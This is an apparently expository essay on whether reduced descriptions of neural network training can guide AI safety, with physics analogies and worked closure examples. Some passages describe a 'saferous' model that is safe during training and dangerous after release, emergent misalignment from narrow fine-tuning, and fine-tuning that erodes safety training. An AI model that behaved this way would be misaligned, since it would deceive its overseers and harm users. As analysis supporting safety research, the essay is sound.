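# Can low-dimensional effective theories of neural network training be trusted as guides for AI safety?

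## What reduced descriptions of training are and why safety work would use them

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters or weights, which are set by training. The largest networks have trillions of parameters, too many for anyone to follow through a training run, so researchers track a handful of quantities instead, such as the average error, the steepness of the error surface, the distance from some starting point, or a score on a test of behaviour. A reduced description is an account of training that follows far fewer quantities than the network has parameters. AI safety researchers could use a few trustworthy numbers to predict how a model will turn out while there is still time to stop training. Whether this works depends largely on which quantities they track and what standard of trustworthiness those quantities must meet.

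### How training works

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists four ingredients of a training system. The architecture fixes how layers of simple operations combine into one function f(x; θ), where x is an input and θ is all the parameters. The dataset supplies examples. The loss L(θ) is a number that measures how badly the network does on those examples, and the learning rule changes θ to reduce the loss. A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, averaged over the text.

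The basic learning rule is gradient descent:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ)

The gradient ∇L is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, giving how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Each step moves every parameter a short way against its slope, and the learning rate η sets the length of the step. In practice, engineers estimate the gradient from a small random batch of examples, a method called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) points out that practitioners almost never use the whole dataset at every step, even though the methods they do use are conceptually based on that version. Theories of training often start from the whole-dataset version, so they need further work before they apply to a real model.

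The Hessian is a square table whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope of the loss along parameter i changes as parameter j moves. For a billion parameters, the table would have a billion billion entries, so researchers compute only a few of its eigenvalues, which are the curvatures along particular directions. The largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness. To see why it matters, suppose the loss along one direction is ½λw², where λ is the curvature and w is the position relative to the minimum. The slope is λw, so one step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes w to (1 − ηλ)w. Each step brings w closer to the minimum if λ is below 2/η, but overshoots and lands farther up the opposite side if λ is above 2/η.

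Developers train a modern language model in stages. Pretraining teaches the model to predict an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as instructions paired with good answers. Reinforcement learning scores the model's outputs and adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Safety training, such as teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests, mostly happens after pretraining. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that these methods all work by changing the data that the model in effect learns from. Engineers choose examples or rewards and hope that gradient descent produces a network that behaves as they want, rather than writing that behavior into the parameters themselves.

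### What a reduced description can keep

Reduced descriptions of training are modeled on those in physics, such as the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature without tracking each molecule. Simon and colleagues use it as an example of a law derived for infinitely many particles that still holds well for a real parcel of gas. The values of the quantities a description keeps make up a macrostate, and many different networks can share one, just as many arrangements of molecules share one temperature. A reduced description becomes an effective theory when it has its own laws, a stated range of validity and an estimate of its error. It can have its own laws only if the quantities it keeps determine their own future values without further detail, a property called closure.

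Some descriptions keep quantities about optimisation, mainly the loss and the sharpness. These take little compute to record, especially the loss, and they come closest to having laws. For example, *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) replaces the oscillating path of gradient descent with a smooth one that includes a steady force holding the sharpness down, and finds that the smooth path tracks the real one accurately over long stretches. The smooth path averages out the oscillations but still includes every parameter.

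Other descriptions keep a position in parameter space, or progress along a few directions in it. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, presents a case that Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli solved exactly. Take a network with two layers, each of which only multiplies its input by a matrix, so that the whole network amounts to one matrix. The correlations between the inputs and the desired outputs split into independent modes. Each mode pairs a pattern in the input with a pattern in the output and has a strength s. The amount a of a mode that the network has learned then obeys

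τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

where τ sets the unit of time. Growth is slow while a is near zero, speeds up, and dies away as a approaches s. So each mode switches on in a burst, strong modes before weak ones, and when the bursts are well separated the training error comes down like a staircase. One number per mode stands in for every entry of both matrices. The price lies in the assumptions: no nonlinear operations, inputs rescaled so that they have no correlations among themselves, and starting weights that already line up with the modes. Two-dimensional pictures of the loss landscape, and maps of the region around a model in which its safety survives, also keep positions, with far less mathematics behind them.

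A reduced description can instead use measures of behaviour. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) scored three language models on 24 traits, including cooperation, power-seeking and compliance with harmful requests. They used prompting or training to increase one trait at a time and measured how the others changed. Three clusters of traits accounted for about half the variance. One method in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compresses further, reducing a model's scores on many benchmarks to one number. This number is the first principal component, the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation.

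Optimisation quantities have equations but are only distantly related to how a model behaves, while nobody has an equation for how the quantities that measure behaviour directly change during training. Half the variance is also a lot to discard, because the dangerous trait might be in that half.

### What safety work would want from one

Simon and colleagues give a general reason for wanting a theory: "it is difficult to regulate a technology that we cannot clearly describe."

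One use is to warn developers before a dangerous change. Levine describes a candidate signal, the local learning coefficient, which measures how plentiful nearby parameter settings are that perform almost as well as the one training has reached. A lower value means there are more of them and, in this theory, that the solution is simpler. The estimated coefficient sometimes jumps during training, and researchers interpret the jumps as the formation of new internal structure. A developer could in principle watch for jumps and inspect the model at each one. So far the evidence comes from relatively small networks, and validation is preliminary. New structure also need not make a model more dangerous, and developers would soon ignore a warning that every new skill triggered.

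A forecast for a model that does not exist yet would be even more useful, because a developer could act on it before spending the money to train the model. Scaling laws, which are empirical formulas relating loss to model size, data and computing power, already forecast loss. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues compare the practice to industrial chemistry, but note a large difference. Engineers can hit a target loss, but they do not know the exact properties of the resulting model in advance. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), nonetheless proposes that developers compare their pretraining losses and use them to inform shared safety standards. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), accepts that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but objects, among other things, that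 it does not account for the reinforcement learning that follows.

Safety work might also use reduced descriptions to gain assurance that fine-tuning will not undo safety training. According to Hunter and colleagues, Qi and others found in 2023 that a few adversarially designed examples could compromise a model's safety training, and that harmless data could also weaken it to a lesser degree. Hunter and colleagues also describe emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, produces bad conduct across many unrelated subjects. In their own experiments, fine-tuning models to be more cooperative raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 standard deviations, the opposite of what human psychology would predict. Any useful assurance would therefore need to cover datasets that look harmless.

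### Equal loss, different conduct

The main difficulty with reduced descriptions is that they can predict the loss accurately without providing any information about how the model will act on inputs unlike its training data.

Differences in loss need not match differences in behavior, even on a single familiar question with two possible answers. In an example from *Against All Likelihood* (2026), a model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.51 chooses correctly and has a loss of 0.67, while a model that gives it 0.49 chooses wrongly and has a loss of 0.71. A third model that gives it only 0.01 also chooses wrongly, but its loss is 4.6.

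On unfamiliar inputs the gap can be total. Levine's example is a video-game agent trained on levels where a coin always sat at the right-hand end. "Go to the coin" and "move right" fit those levels equally well. The agent learned to move right, and it still went right when the experimenters moved the coin. If two networks share a macrostate but act differently, no law written in terms of that macrostate, however precise, can predict which action will follow, so the description has to keep another quantity.

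*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) applies the same point to safety training. Let E be any condition that holds throughout training and fails after release, and let "saferous" mean safe while E holds and dangerous otherwise. Every safe training example is also a saferous one, so the data alone cannot distinguish a safe model from a saferous model. By itself, this argument proves little about real networks, because it applies equally to any learner and gives no reason to think that gradient descent ever finds the saferous rule. We also need to know which solutions training tends to find among those that fit the data.

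Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues propose a way training could arrive at a bad solution. A Bayesian learner spreads probability over all parameter settings, and it gives more to regions with a lower free energy, which is roughly nℓ + λ log n. Here n is the number of examples, ℓ is the average loss in the region and λ is its local learning coefficient. Suppose a simple but misaligned solution has a loss 0.01 higher than a complex, aligned one, and a λ lower by 10 (the numbers are only for illustration). Until 0.01n overtakes 10 log n, at around 9,100 examples, the learner gives the misaligned solution more probability even though the aligned one fits the data better. Whether gradient descent behaves like this Bayesian learner is an open question, which Levine lists among the problems for mathematicians to solve. The calculation therefore shows one way training could fail, but doesn't estimate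 how often that happens.

Deployed models show some sign of the difficulty. *aiXamine* (2026) reports that language models' safety behaviour varies a good deal between categories of risk. It interprets this as a kind of overfitting, in which safety training raises refusals in the scenarios it targets but carries over poorly to others. That explanation is a guess, since the tests measure only the models' outputs.

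Loss is still useful. Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that it has held up remarkably well as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have gone out of date, and that improvements in loss have accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity. This is evidence about what models can do, but a safety case must also address what they will do, which is much more weakly linked to loss.

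### Describing, predicting and bounding

"It works" can mean at least three things when someone recommends a reduced description.

The least demanding claim about a reduced description is that it describes a finished run. A researcher looks back at the recorded parameters and finds that a few numbers summarise them well. Such a summary can be real knowledge, but it may not predict the next run. Levine reports that networks trained on the multiplication table of a finite group build their answers out of recognisable algebraic components, but which components a network uses varies with the random starting point, and researchers find out only after training.

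Predicting a new run is more demanding because the researcher must commit to a forecast before the result is in. Hunter and colleagues tested several ways of forecasting how fine-tuning one trait would shift the others, and scored them by rank correlation, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relation. The best method, running the same fine-tuning on different models, reached 0.71. Prompting the model to show the trait reached 0.58. Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5, based on descriptions of the experiment, reached about 0.35 at best. Hunter and colleagues conclude that generalisation "remains hard to predict", and even their most accurate forecast required running the experiment on other models first.

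A worst-case bound limits how bad things can get under given conditions, including conditions that an adversary picks. Simon and colleagues say that the theories they survey favour "accurate average-case predictions over rigorous worst-case bounds". That choice is sensible for a science of training, and it has produced most of the successes. But a forecast that a model will refuse 99.9% of dangerous requests, even if correct, leaves a thousand answered in every million, and an attacker will look for those. Bounds can also be true but uninformative. Large networks can fit data whose labels are pure noise, and Levine notes that the classical guarantees, which are based on parameter counts, therefore cannot explain why networks generalise.

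A description can therefore forecast well without bounding anything, or provide a bound without forecasting well. Developers planning their next training run need a prediction and a realistic estimate of its error. To promise that safety training will survive fine-tuning, they need a bound, because a developer who releases a model's weights can't control what data other people will train it on.

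## How physics decides when a reduced description can be trusted

Physicists constantly use reduced descriptions and can often say in advance how large the error will be. Manohar (2018), in *Introduction to Effective Field Theories*, points out that engineers design bridges using Newton's laws, the theory of elasticity and a few measured properties of steel, without needing to know the mass of the Higgs boson. Four conditions justify most of physicists' confidence in these descriptions.

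- The scales are separate. An atom is about ten billion times smaller than a one-metre steel beam, so the bending of the beam depends on its atoms only through averages such as stiffness.
- The kept variables are closed. The mass, momentum and energy at each point of a fluid are enough to determine how all three will change next.
- A small parameter controls the error. From a distance r, a cluster of electric charges of size a looks like a single point charge, with corrections in powers of a/r. At a hundred times the cluster's size, each further correction is roughly a hundred times smaller than the one before.
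- The point of breakdown is known. The usual equations for a flowing gas fail once molecules travel about as far between collisions as the channel is wide, and anyone can calculate that distance in advance.

A description can be fairly accurate without meeting these conditions. Manohar's example is a simple model of quarks that predicts the properties of protons and similar particles to within about 25%. The model is not the first term of a series, so nobody can calculate a second term to improve its predictions or estimate their error. Its success with particles that physicists have already measured gives little assurance that it will be as accurate for the next one.

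### Fermi's theory of the weak force

The weak force causes certain radioactive decays, such as that of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron. In 1933 Enrico Fermi treated decays of this kind as four particles meeting at a single point, with one constant, G_F, for the strength of the interaction. Physicists now know that the particles exchange another particle, the W boson, whose mass M_W is about 80 GeV (a GeV, or gigaelectronvolt, is roughly the energy equivalent of a proton's mass). In the full theory, the strength of a process that passes energy E through the W is proportional to 1/(M_W² − E²). Manohar expands this for small E:

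1/(M_W² − E²) = (1/M_W²) (1 + E²/M_W² + E⁴/M_W⁴ + …)

Fermi's theory keeps only the first term of the series, so its fractional error is (E/M_W)², where E is the available energy and M_W is the W boson's mass, about 80 GeV. A decaying muon has about 0.1 GeV available, so the error is roughly 2 in a million. At 40 GeV the error is 25%. Including the second term would reduce it to about 6%, and including the third would reduce it to under 2%. At 80 GeV the series stops converging, so adding terms no longer helps. Collisions at that energy can also produce W bosons, which Fermi's theory doesn't contain.

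This account of the error uses the mass of the W, which Fermi did not know. According to *Bottoms Up* (2022), Fermi's theory explicitly specifies the scale at which it breaks down. But estimates of that scale made from within the theory are too high. The muon's lifetime of 2.2 microseconds fixes G_F, and converting G_F into an energy gives around 300 GeV. *Gedanken Worlds without Higgs* (2009) instead uses the chance that two particles scatter off each other, which in Fermi's theory grows with energy until it exceeds what the rules of probability permit, at about 620 GeV. The W's mass is 80.4 GeV, about an eighth of that. The theory can't determine this mass because G_F depends only on the ratio g²/M_W², where g is the strength with which particles couple to the W. A weak coupling to a light particle therefore gives the same G_F as a strong coupling to a heavy one. So a theory's own estimate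 of where it breaks down is an upper limit, and the theory can fail at a much lower energy.

Physicists got a better estimate of the energy at which the simple theory needed replacing by measuring the first correction to it. Manohar recounts how experimenters studied parity violation, a difference between a process and its mirror image, in electrons scattering at different energies. They worked out the mass of the Z boson, the W's neutral partner, from how the violation changed with energy, and that mass gave them the estimate.

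Even a correct error estimate applies only to a particular prediction, and Manohar writes that "there is no universal rule that can be unthinkingly followed". The weak force shifts the energy levels of hydrogen so slightly that physicists can ignore it unless they want an accuracy of about 10⁻¹³ electronvolts. But it is the main cause of parity violation in atoms, so a calculation of parity violation that left it out would miss the entire effect.

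### Slow manifolds

Scales can also separate in time. A slow manifold is a low-dimensional surface to which a system quickly relaxes and along which it then drifts slowly. Take two variables, with ε a small positive number:

ε dx/dt = −x + y

dy/dt = −y

Because ε is small, x changes quickly unless it is close to y. The obvious reduced description sets ε to zero, which gives x = y, and follows y alone. To find the true slow manifold, try x = cy for some constant c. Then dx/dt = −cy, and the first equation becomes −εcy = −cy + y, so c = 1/(1 − ε). The true manifold is

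x = y/(1 − ε)

and the guess x = y falls short of it by a fraction ε. At ε = 0.01 the guess is 1% off, and at ε = 0.5 it is 50% off. Since 1/(1 − ε) = 1 + ε + ε² + …, this is the same series as Fermi's, with ε in place of (E/M_W)². Using x = (1 + ε)y cuts the errors to 0.01% and 25%. At ε = 1 the two variables relax at the same rate and the formula breaks down.

Trajectories that start away from the manifold approach it quickly, because the gap between x and y/(1 − ε) shrinks as e^(−t/ε). If ε = 0.01 and the system starts at x = 5 and y = 1, the gap falls from about 4 to about 0.03 by time 0.05, while y falls by only 5%. After that, y alone is almost enough to determine x.

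Most systems are too complicated to solve like this, and Fenichel's theorem covers many of them. It requires a bounded piece of the surface obtained by setting ε to zero to be normally hyperbolic. This means that if the slow variables are frozen and the fast ones are nudged, the nudge shrinks or grows exponentially, at a rate that stays above some positive minimum across the whole piece. *Computational singular perturbation method for nonstandard slow-fast systems* (2019) states that, for small enough ε, a true slow manifold then exists within a distance of order ε of this piece, and the motion along it approaches the reduced motion as ε shrinks. *Characterizing Slow Exit and Entrance Points* (2012) adds that the slow manifold keeps the stability of the original surface, so an attracting surface gives an attracting slow manifold. According to *Emergent Higher-Order Structure from Fast Adaptive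 Networks* (2026), nearby trajectories come within order ε of an attracting slow manifold in a time of order ε|log ε|.

"Small enough" does not specify a numerical threshold. The worked example is stable at ε = 0.5, but the reduced description is still wrong by half.

The guarantee also fails if the fast direction loses its stability. *Local theory for spatio-temporal canards and delayed bifurcations* (2019) locates the failure where an eigenvalue of the fast motion crosses the imaginary axis, which is the point where nudges stop dying away and start to grow. A simple example shows how hard this can be to notice. Let ε dx/dt = yx, and let y rise steadily from −1 at a rate of 1. The state x = 0 attracts while y is negative and repels once y is positive. The solution is

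x = x₀ exp((y² − 1)/(2ε))

where x₀ is the starting value. With ε = 0.01, x has shrunk by a factor of about 10²² when y reaches 0 and stability is lost. At y = 0.9 it is still less than a ten-thousandth of x₀, and only at y = 1 does it return to its starting size. For nearly the whole unstable stretch, the description "x stays at zero" fits the data superbly. Neishtadt (2026), in *On Maximal Delay of Stability Loss for Dynamical Bifurcations*, studies equilibria that lose stability by starting to oscillate. If the equations are smooth enough (analytic), such a delay is inevitable, and the slow parameter moves on by a substantial amount however slowly it changes.

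Random disturbances shorten the delay. In the example, a disturbance of one millionth at y = 0 grows to size 1 by about y = 0.53. But a good fit so far isn't evidence that the description remains valid. Someone relying on it has to measure the stability of the fast direction directly, as researchers can do for gradient descent by comparing the sharpness with 2/η.

### What happens to the discarded variables

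Variables that a reduced description leaves out continue to influence the ones it keeps. Suppose y is the variable of interest and x is one we would like to ignore:

dy/dt = −ay + bx

dx/dt = cy − kx

The second equation has an exact solution, in which x(t) depends on its own starting value and on all the past values of y. Putting that solution into the first equation removes x:

dy/dt = −a y(t) + bc ∫₀ᵗ e^(−ks) y(t − s) ds + b e^(−kt) x(0)

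The equation for y is still exact, but it now has two new terms. The integral is a memory term, which makes the rate of change of y depend on earlier values of y. The last term depends on the starting value of x, which someone who tracks only y doesn't know. This term is a single unknown number that fades away when there is one hidden variable, but it can look like noise when there are billions.

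The memory lasts for a time of about 1/k. If k is large, y hardly changes over that time, and the integral is close to (bc/k) y(t). The equation for y then depends only on the present value of y, so the description is closed. This is the slow manifold again, because x settles quickly to about (c/k)y when k is large.

The Mori–Zwanzig formalism carries out the same elimination for systems of many particles. *Projection operators in statistical mechanics* (te Vrugt and Wittkowski, 2020) derives an exact equation for any chosen set of variables, with a term for their present values, a memory term that depends on their past values, and a noise term. The memory term becomes negligible if the chosen variables change much more slowly than everything else, but the formalism does not determine which variables to choose. For a fluid, te Vrugt and Wittkowski recommend the densities of mass, momentum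 and energy. Keeping only the mass density requires the strong assumption that the other two relax as fast as the mass density changes.

*Mathematical and Physical Ideas for Climate Science* (2013) notes that the exact equation does not by itself simplify the problem of prediction. Widder and Schilling (2026) write in *Generalised Langevin Dynamics* that researchers often use the method "in an uncontrolled manner", and that its general derivations remain heuristic. They show that the most common version, Mori's, holds for so many kinds of systems that it reveals nothing specific about any of them.

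Widder and Schilling object to using it for simulation on practical grounds. Modellers commonly measure how a quantity correlates with its own past, calculate the memory term from those correlations, and add Gaussian noise to represent the discarded variables. They show that if the quantity itself is Gaussian, the simulation only reproduces the correlations used to build it. Drawing random curves directly from a Gaussian distribution with the same correlations gives the same result with less numerical error. To predict something new, a modeller must already have good approximations of the memory and the noise. Similarly, fitting a memory term to recorded curves from old training runs would summarise those runs without predicting a different one.

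### Fluids and the Knudsen number

Fluids show how a closed description can come with a check on its own validity. Adding up the masses, momenta and energies of the molecules at each point gives equations for those three densities, but the equations also contain the internal stress and heat flow, which depend on finer details of how the molecules move. Equations for the stress and heat flow would contain further unknowns, and so on without end. Physicists close the set with the Chapman–Enskog expansion, which assumes that frequent collisions keep the molecules near local equilibrium. The stress and heat flow can then be calculated from the local temperature and velocity and their gradients, which gives the Navier–Stokes equations.

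The small parameter in this expansion is the Knudsen number, Kn = λ/L, where λ is the mean free path, the average distance a molecule travels between collisions, and L is the size of the flow. Xiao, Schotthöfer and Frank (2022), in *Predicting continuum breakdown with deep neural networks*, give the usual ranges. In air at room temperature and pressure λ is about 68 nanometres, which turns the ranges into channel widths:

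| Knudsen number | Regime | Channel width in ordinary air |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.001 | continuum: fluid equations hold | above 68 micrometres |
| 0.001 to 0.1 | slip: gas slides along the walls | 0.68 to 68 micrometres |
| 0.1 to 10 | transition | 6.8 to 680 nanometres |
| above 10 | free molecular: molecules mostly hit walls | below 6.8 nanometres |

A single Knudsen number averaged over a whole flow can hide regions where the fluid equations fail. Around a fast aircraft, for example, the density may change sharply within a thin layer. Engineers therefore also calculate a local Knudsen number, which is the mean free path times the gradient of a quantity such as density, divided by the value of that quantity. A common rule treats the fluid equations as failing where this number exceeds 0.05. Kara, Yakhot and Ekinci (2017), in *Generalized Knudsen Number for Unsteady Fluid Flow*, show that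 the equations can also fail in a large vessel if the flow oscillates too fast for collisions to restore equilibrium.

Xiao and colleagues point out that a fluid simulation cannot verify its own validity. The fluid equations are valid if the molecules' velocities are close to the distribution that the expansion assumes, but the simulation has already discarded those velocities. Any rule like 0.05 is therefore a proxy. Xiao and colleagues built a better one by training a small neural network to recognise from the fluid variables where the fluid equations disagree with the more detailed Boltzmann equation, which follows the distribution of velocities. To train the network, they had to solve the Boltzmann equation.

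Coarse-graining can also push a system closer to the point where the reduced description fails. The mean free path in water is about 0.3 nanometres, but *Hydrodynamic interactions and Brownian forces in colloidal suspensions* warns that replacing the liquid's molecules with coarser simulated particles typically lengthens the mean free path and so raises the Knudsen number.

Engineers trusted the fluid equations long before anyone proved that they follow from the motion of molecules. *On particles and waves* (Kenig, 2026) describes how Yu Deng, Zaher Hani and Xiao Ma proved this for a thin gas of hard spheres. The proof was difficult because Boltzmann's equation treats colliding molecules as statistically independent, but molecules that collide repeatedly could build up correlations. Deng, Hani and Ma showed that the effect of these correlations becomes negligible as the molecules become smaller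 and more numerous. Water is not a thin gas, so trust in the fluid equations for water still rests on experiments and small Knudsen numbers. We could likewise trust a reduced description of training without a full proof if it had been tested widely and we knew what to measure to detect its limits.

### Sloppy models and renormalization

Many models have parameters that nobody can determine from data, and predict well anyway. Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013), in *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*, explain this with the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly a small parameter change in each direction alters the model's output probabilities. Its entries are

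gᵢⱼ = −Σₓ P(x) ∂² log P(x) / ∂θᵢ∂θⱼ

where the sum runs over the possible observations x and P(x) is the probability that the model assigns to each. A large eigenvalue marks a stiff direction, along which a small change is easy to detect. A small eigenvalue marks a sloppy one. In models of radioactive decay, cell biology and a neural network, Machta and colleagues found eigenvalues spread across at least ten powers of ten. Pinning down a direction at the bottom of that range would take about ten billion times as much data as the stiffest one.

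The simplest example is a particle that hops along a line. Seven parameters give the chances of staying put or moving up to three places either way. After one hop, the positions of many such particles reveal all seven equally well. After many hops, the particles form a bell-shaped cloud, and only three combinations of the parameters matter much: how fast the total number grows, how fast the cloud drifts and how fast it spreads. Anyone who observes only the late cloud can use the diffusion equation and ignore the other combinations.

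A direction is sloppy only relative to some set of measurements. The hopping and magnet models that Machta and colleagues studied are not sloppy when observed in full detail, and experiments designed to measure one parameter at a time would find no hierarchy of stiff and sloppy directions. A sum of two decaying exponentials is a simple case of the standard example in *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (2015). Up to time 1, a sum with decay rates of 1.0 and 1.2 differs by at most 0.5% from one with two equal rates of 1.1, so an experimenter with ordinary instruments would call the difference between the rates irrelevant. By time 10, the first sum is 54% larger than the second. Likewise, a direction that is sloppy for a language model's average loss may be stiff for its answers to rare, dangerous requests.

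Renormalization is a systematic way to find which parameters still matter after coarse-graining. The physicist averages over small details or drops them, works out which parameters describe the coarser system, and repeats. Parameters that stay important are called relevant, and those that fade are called irrelevant. Machta and colleagues applied a version of this to the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down. They gave the model 13 parameters and observed fewer and fewer of its sites. Near the temperature at which the material becomes magnetic, two eigenvalues stayed large, those for temperature and for the external magnetic field, while the others shrank at each step. Very different materials can behave alike near such a transition because they differ in parameters that fade.

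### What does not carry over to networks

These methods are appealing for networks with billions of parameters, and Lauren proposes a research programme on renormalization for the AI safety organisation PIBBSS, while acknowledging the differences from physics. Manohar calls locality, the principle that things interact directly only with what is near them, the key ingredient of effective field theories. Locality lets a physicist average over a small region and lose little. A network's parameters are not arranged this way. Shuffling the neurons in an ordinary fully connected layer, along with their connections, leaves the function exactly the same, so it doesn't matter which neurons are next to each other. Networks also have no obvious counterpart of energy for sorting effects into large and small.

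Lauren suggests several possible substitutes for physical scale, including the sequence of layers and measures of how similarly a network represents different inputs. In physics, several ways of coarse-graining often lead to the same large-scale description, but in some known cases only one gives useful predictions. Even with a good measure of scale, networks lack levels separated by many powers of ten, whereas Fermi's theory was so accurate because of the gap between 0.1 and 80 GeV.

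Sloppiness might partly make up for this, since Machta and colleagues found it in models where nobody can identify separate scales. But the eigenvalues of a sloppy model tend to be spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, with no gap to mark where to stop, so the first direction left out may be almost as important as the last one kept.

Physicists also know which terms their theories can contain, because symmetries rule out the rest. Manohar gives the example of light scattering off light, where ignoring one symmetry of electromagnetism, gauge invariance, changes the estimated rate for visible light by more than 40 powers of ten. Networks have some symmetries, such as the shuffling of neurons, but researchers have no comparably complete list of what can affect a model's behaviour. A reduced description that is closed for one purpose may also not be closed for another. Wang, Li and colleagues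 (2026), in *Dynamical coarse-graining of neural-network training*, prove exact closure for a small network, but the averages they keep determine its outputs only on the training inputs.

The laws of physics stay the same from one experiment to the next, so physicists can measure the Fermi constant, G_F, in muon decay and use it decades later, in another laboratory, to calculate other weak decays. AI developers change the data, architecture, learning rule and rewards between one model and the next, often all at once. A constant that fits one training run may therefore not fit the next, and the description may fail at a different point.

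## Predicting the training of small and wide networks from averages

Some networks are simple enough that researchers can derive a reduced description of their training from the learning rule, instead of fitting one to recorded runs. Wang and colleagues do this for small networks. They replace gradient descent with gradient flow, its limit for very small steps, which turns training into a differential equation.

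### A network with two weights

Their first network has two weights, a and w, and its output is u = aw. The desired output is 2 and the loss is ½(u − 2)². Gradient flow moves each weight against its slope:

da/dt = −(u − 2)w

dw/dt = −(u − 2)a

The output changes at the rate w da/dt + a dw/dt, which gives

du/dt = −(a² + w²)(u − 2)

A copy of the network with weights (1, 1) and another with weights (2, 1/2) both output 1 and have the same loss, but the first starts learning at speed 2 and the second at speed 4.25. By time 0.25, their outputs are about 1.46 and 1.69. The output alone therefore doesn't predict training, even for a network with two weights.

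The missing quantity is K = a² + w². It changes at the rate 2a da/dt + 2w dw/dt, which equals −4aw(u − 2), so the pair (u, K) obeys

du/dt = −K(u − 2)

dK/dt = −4u(u − 2)

The weights no longer appear, so the description is closed. But it follows two numbers in place of two weights and saves nothing.

A saving is possible because a² and w² always change at the same rate, so their difference λ = a² − w² keeps its starting value. Marcotte, Peyré and Gribonval (2025), in *Intrinsic training dynamics of deep neural networks*, use this to write K in terms of u:

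du/dt = −√(λ² + 4u²) (u − 2)

One variable is now enough if we know λ, which is 0 for the first copy and 3.75 for the second. When λ is 0 and u is positive, the equation becomes du/dt = 2u(2 − u), the same growth law that Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli found for a single mode of a two-layer linear network.

### When a few quantities obey their own law

Wang and colleagues prove a general version of this test. Let z be the list of kept quantities. Under some smoothness conditions, z obeys its own law exactly when any two parameter settings with the same z also have the same dz/dt. This is because a law written in terms of z can give only one speed for each value of z, and if all settings with that value have the same speed, the law assigns that speed to it. A single pair of networks with the same z but different dz/dt therefore refutes a claim of exact closure, as the copies with speeds 2 and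 4.25 do for u.

Conserved quantities like λ can restore closure in some larger networks. Marcotte and colleagues show that this works for ReLU networks of any depth (ReLU is a simple type of neuron, described below) from a dense set of starting weights, if the description keeps certain products of weights along paths through the network. But in linear networks, if the description keeps only the product of the weight matrices, which is all that the output depends on, closure generally requires specially balanced starting weights.

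Random starting weights almost never have that balance. Tao (2026), in *When Parameter Gradient Flows Close in Representation Space*, shows that for two-layer linear networks whose hidden layer is wider than both the input and the output, the probability of exact closure is zero unless the input and output are single numbers, as in the two-weight example. This notion of closure is demanding because one law has to work for every possible loss. Tao notes that the result does not rule out approximate closure or a simpler description for one particular loss. *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (2026) uses a weaker notion, in which summary statistics need to obey their own law only in the limit of many dimensions. Something like this is probably the best available for realistic networks, so the size of the error matters.

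### Fifteen averages in place of 720 parameters

Wang and colleagues also found an exact reduction that does save dimensions. Their network has one hidden layer of m ReLU neurons and computes

f(x) = (1/m) Σ aᵢ max(0, wᵢx + bᵢ)

A neuron is "on" at an input x if wᵢx + bᵢ is positive, and otherwise contributes nothing. The trick is to group together the neurons that are on at the same training inputs. All the neurons in a group feel the same two pushes, p and q, which depend only on the current training errors:

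da/dt = pw + qb

dw/dt = pa

db/dt = qa

The rate of change of a product of two weights then involves only other products of two weights. For example, aw changes at the rate p(a² + w²) + q(wb). These equations keep the same form when averaged over the group, so the averages of aw, ab, wb, a² + w² and a² + b² form a closed set. These averages also determine the network's outputs on the training inputs.

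The experiment used 240 neurons (720 parameters) and three training inputs at −1, 0 and 1. The neurons fell into three groups, giving 15 averages. Wang and colleagues ran the full equations and the reduced ones separately from time 0 to time 0.17, and the outputs differed by about 10⁻¹³, which is rounding error. The reduced equations follow from the full ones by algebra, so the two had to agree, which makes the match less impressive as a forecast. The experiment does show that a nonlinear network can have an exact description 48 times smaller than its list of parameters.

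The equations hold only while no neuron switches on or off at a training input. When a neuron switches, it moves to another group, and its contribution to the averages must move too. The averages don't record individual weights, so they can't be used to work out when a neuron will switch or how large its contribution is. Wang and colleagues confirmed that no neuron had switched by tracking all 240 of them. This check, like the one for the fluid simulations, required detail that the description leaves out.

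The saving also relies on each input being a single number. The same algebra works for inputs made of d numbers, but each group then needs (d + 1)(d + 4)/2 averages. That is 5 when d is 1 and 502,502 when d is 1,000. A neuron with 1,000 inputs has 1,002 parameters, so a group would need more than 500 neurons to have fewer averages than parameters.

Wang and colleagues next tested whether one set of equations works across network sizes. They trained networks of 60, 120, 240, 480, 960 and 1,920 neurons from 36 random starts each, and compared them with a single solution based on the averages expected for infinitely many neurons. The average of m independent values typically differs from its expected value by an amount proportional to 1/√m, so the error should fall with a slope of −0.5 on a logarithmic plot. The measured slopes were −0.49 for the starting averages and −0.50 for the largest error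 in the outputs. Going from 60 neurons to 1,920 therefore reduces the prediction error by a factor of about 5.7. This is good evidence that the equations also work at other widths when the data and learning rule stay the same.

They claim no such closure for smooth neurons such as GELU and SiLU, which are common in language models. Two networks can also share all 15 averages throughout training yet give different outputs at an input outside the training data, such as x = 0.5. This is because the averages do not determine where between 0 and 1 each neuron switches on.

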